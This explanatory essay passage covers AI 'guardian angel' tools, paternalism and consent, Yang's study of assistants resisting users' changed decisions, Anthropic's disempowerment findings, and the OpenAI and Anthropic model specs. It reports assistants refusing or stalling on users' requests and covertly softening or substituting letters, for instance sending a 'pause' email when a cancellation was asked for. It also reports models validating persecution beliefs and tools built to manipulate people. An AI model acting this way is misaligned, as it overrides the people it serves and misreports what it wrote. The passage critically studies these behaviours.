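2. **Detecting risk.** Some classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories, look for common kinds of trouble, such as legal, financial, privacy or personal problems. Others look for signs that the user is tired, rushed or upset.
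3. **Choosing a response.** Depending on the severity, the system does nothing, shows a small visual cue, asks a gentle question or gives a detailed warning. If the user has chosen this option, it can also alert a trusted person.

The writer could then ask for a calmer version, put the email off until morning, get a second opinion or send it as it is. Forethought wants the system to aim for what she will endorse later, even when that differs from what she feels like doing now. An immediate thumbs-up is therefore a poor measure of success, and asking her a few days later would be better.

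Such a system would have to be very accurate for people to put up with it. If someone sends 200 messages a week and would regret one of them, a detector that catches 90% of regrettable messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce about 11 false alarms for every correct one. To get that down to one for one, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.45% of harmless messages. Forethought accepts that people probably won't tolerate guardian angels until they are highly reliable.

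Forethought also warns of "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. A developer could build one with much the same technology. For example, software that detects when someone is tired and worried about money can advise them to wait until morning, or it can offer them a loan.

### The charge of paternalism

Forethought expects some people to find guardian angels too paternalistic, and suggests presenting them as a way of catching silly mistakes. A friendlier description doesn't answer the objection. A better answer is that paternalism usually means overriding someone's choice for their own good, whereas the user chose the guardian angel, can still send the email and can switch the system off at any time.

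That answer works only if the user really agreed to it. Manzini and colleagues take three requirements for valid consent from medical ethics: the person is capable of consenting, nobody is forcing them, and they know the relevant facts. If an employer installs a guardian angel on staff laptops, the staff may not be free to refuse. A user who doesn't know that the system can alert their brother hasn't given valid consent, because they are missing a relevant fact.

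Krakauer's story from the *Odyssey* complicates his own side's case here, because Odysseus saved the lotus-eaters in a highly paternalistic way, by dragging them back to the ships in tears. Later in the poem, he orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A guardian angel is easier to defend when people have asked it to restrain them, as Odysseus asked his crew.

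Even when people have agreed to be questioned, the questions may change what they do. The best evidence is an experiment on people who had changed their minds.

### Changing direction

By June the writer may want to drop the novel and see her friends. Even an agent that served her well in January might not go along with that. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies cases in which an assistant acts on the picture of a user it built up over earlier exchanges instead of on what the user now asks for. Yang calls this "relational schema lock-in". It is roughly the opposite of sycophancy, in which a model agrees too readily with whatever the user has just said.

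In one test, six models each advised a simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee. After ten rounds of conversation, the executive asked for a letter that went against the direction of the discussion, such as an offer to bring the employee back. GPT-5.5 wrote the letter in all 45 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only four, and in most of the others it first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. When five of the models received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 letters, so the earlier conversation caused the resistance.

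Users can see when a model refuses, but they may not notice changes to a letter it does write. Of the letters the models wrote, 36% contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies and softer wording. The results were worse in a second scenario, in which a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote what the founder wanted in 9 of 90 runs. In 36 others, they wrote an email that announced only a pause or delay. GPT-5.4, which replaced the model that had readily complied in the Alex scenario, did this in 13 of its 15 runs. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may have changed.

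To test how such behaviour affects people, Yang recruited 360 American adults to take part in an imaginary investment. Each wrote a letter supporting a startup with the help of an AI assistant. Later in the scenario, they withdrew their money and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted six replies for the assistant and randomly assigned each person to one of them. The last column shows how many people said at the end that they wanted only to suspend the investment.

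| What the assistant did | Sent the cancellation (%) | Sent a suspension letter (%) | Sent nothing (%) | Wanted only a suspension (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter as asked | 88 | 0 | 12 | 43 |
| Offered its view, or to go straight ahead | 61 | 0 | 39 | 57 |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55 | 0 | 45 | 57 |
| Questioned it by citing the person's own earlier reason | 47 | 0 | 53 | 65 |
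| Openly objected | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 12 | 75 | 13 | 70 |

The substituted letter is the most worrying case. Three-quarters of the people who received it sent it, even though they could read the full text and ask for changes. They were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than people whose assistant had obeyed. Of the 45 who sent it, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The others may have changed their minds, but the experiment can't show whether they did so before or after sending it.

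The second row matters more for guardian angels. Offering people an opinion, while letting them go straight ahead, cut the share who carried out their decision from 88% to 61%. Some who didn't go ahead may have avoided a mistake. But even a gentle question can affect what people do, and Yang recommends asking such questions only when the stakes are high enough.

The investment was imaginary, and the scenario required everyone to withdraw. Even with the obedient assistant, 43% ended up preferring a suspension, so many participants probably weren't very attached to the decision. People may stick more firmly to plans they made themselves.

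Yang also collected public reports from users, and one resembles the writer's case. A programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The assistant was following a rule the programmer had set, whereas in the troubling cases it relied on its own view of the user. The writer could likewise say in January whether her rule should hold even when she asks for an exception, and how she can end it. Unless she has said the rule should hold, the assistant should follow her latest instruction.

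### How often chatbots displace people's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, looked for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) describes disempowerment as AI undermining people's own judgement about beliefs, values or actions.

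Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. The rate was much higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed others were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people who weren't part of the conversation, or wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send word for word.

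These figures measure the potential for harm in a conversation, not how many people were harmed. A low rate per conversation can also mean a higher rate per person. At one severe case per 1,000 conversations, someone who has three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, would have roughly one severe case a year. But the cases probably cluster among people who discuss personal troubles. Ordinary life administration is likely to be safer than average, because tasks like booking a dentist give little opportunity for judgements about people, although deciding which friends to see is closer to the risky areas.

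Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common over time. The models may have changed, or people may have started bringing them more personal questions. Users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with greater disempowerment potential, which is more troubling for the idea of endorsement. A company that trained its agent to earn good ratings could therefore train it to take over more of its users' judgement, and the users would be pleased with it at the time.

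### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents address this problem. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, and human agency is now one of its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), most of the rules are defaults that users can change.

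In the most relevant passage of its Model Spec, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI tries to avoid two opposite mistakes. A model that follows only the literal instruction, or seeks immediate approval, is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. OpenAI therefore wants the model to mention things the user may have overlooked, such as the likelihood that they will regret an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". This resembles Forethought's guardian angel, with a firmer limit on what the assistant may do.

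OpenAI gave a reason for this restraint earlier, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. If its models chose which instructions to obey based on what was good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tests reliance more directly, treating it as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide it unless they have said they want to improve their own skills. Mowshowitz sees a wider difference in approach, with OpenAI setting out rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue.

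The two companies would probably want similar behaviour in the writer's case. Anthropic's test requires a model to estimate what she would endorse, and OpenAI's rule limits what a model may do with that estimate. An agent could satisfy both by using the estimate to decide when to raise a question, and then letting her answer it.

Models don't always behave as these documents describe. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's reluctance in Yang's test is hard to reconcile with respecting a user's own decisions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

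### Handing over the whole calendar

Suppose the writer now tells her agent to take over her calendar completely. That instruction covers many decisions she hasn't made. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent could carry out the decisions she has made but would have to check its guesses about the rest with her. For example, it could act on "Decline weekday evenings until 30 June, except for family," but if she had only said "Protect my time," it would have to ask her whether that rules out her sister's lunch.

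An end date on a standing instruction matters because the user may stop wanting what she asked for. An agent told to decline invitations will otherwise keep declining them until she notices and objects, and by then some friends may have stopped inviting her. If she sets an end date, the agent stops declining them on that date unless she renews the instruction.

She also needs to decide whether the agent may fill her empty time. An agent that manages her whole calendar could fill a free afternoon with a dental check-up, a call to the insurer and two errands, all of them sensible. After a few months, her days might contain only things that were easy to schedule. She can prevent this by telling the agent to keep certain times free.

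The agent needs to know some private facts to do its job well, and should use them discreetly. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, reports an example from the new Spec in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The model has to leave out the pregnancy the user mentioned in another conversation. Similarly, the writer's agent can turn down a dinner without telling the host that the novel is going badly.

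If the agent changes the substance of something she asked for, it should tell her separately from the message and wait for her approval, as Yang recommends. If she had asked it to refuse a festival invitation outright, a reply saying "perhaps next year" would change her decision, and it is polite enough that she could easily miss the change.

A weekly list of the invitations the agent declined, with reasons, would provide most of the protection she needs. Reading ten entries at 15 seconds each takes two and a half minutes. The agent could also mention, for example, that she hasn't seen a friend in five weeks, and let her decide whether that is a problem. If she finds that she would have accepted half the invitations, she can end the rule that evening, and she shouldn't have to explain why to the agent.
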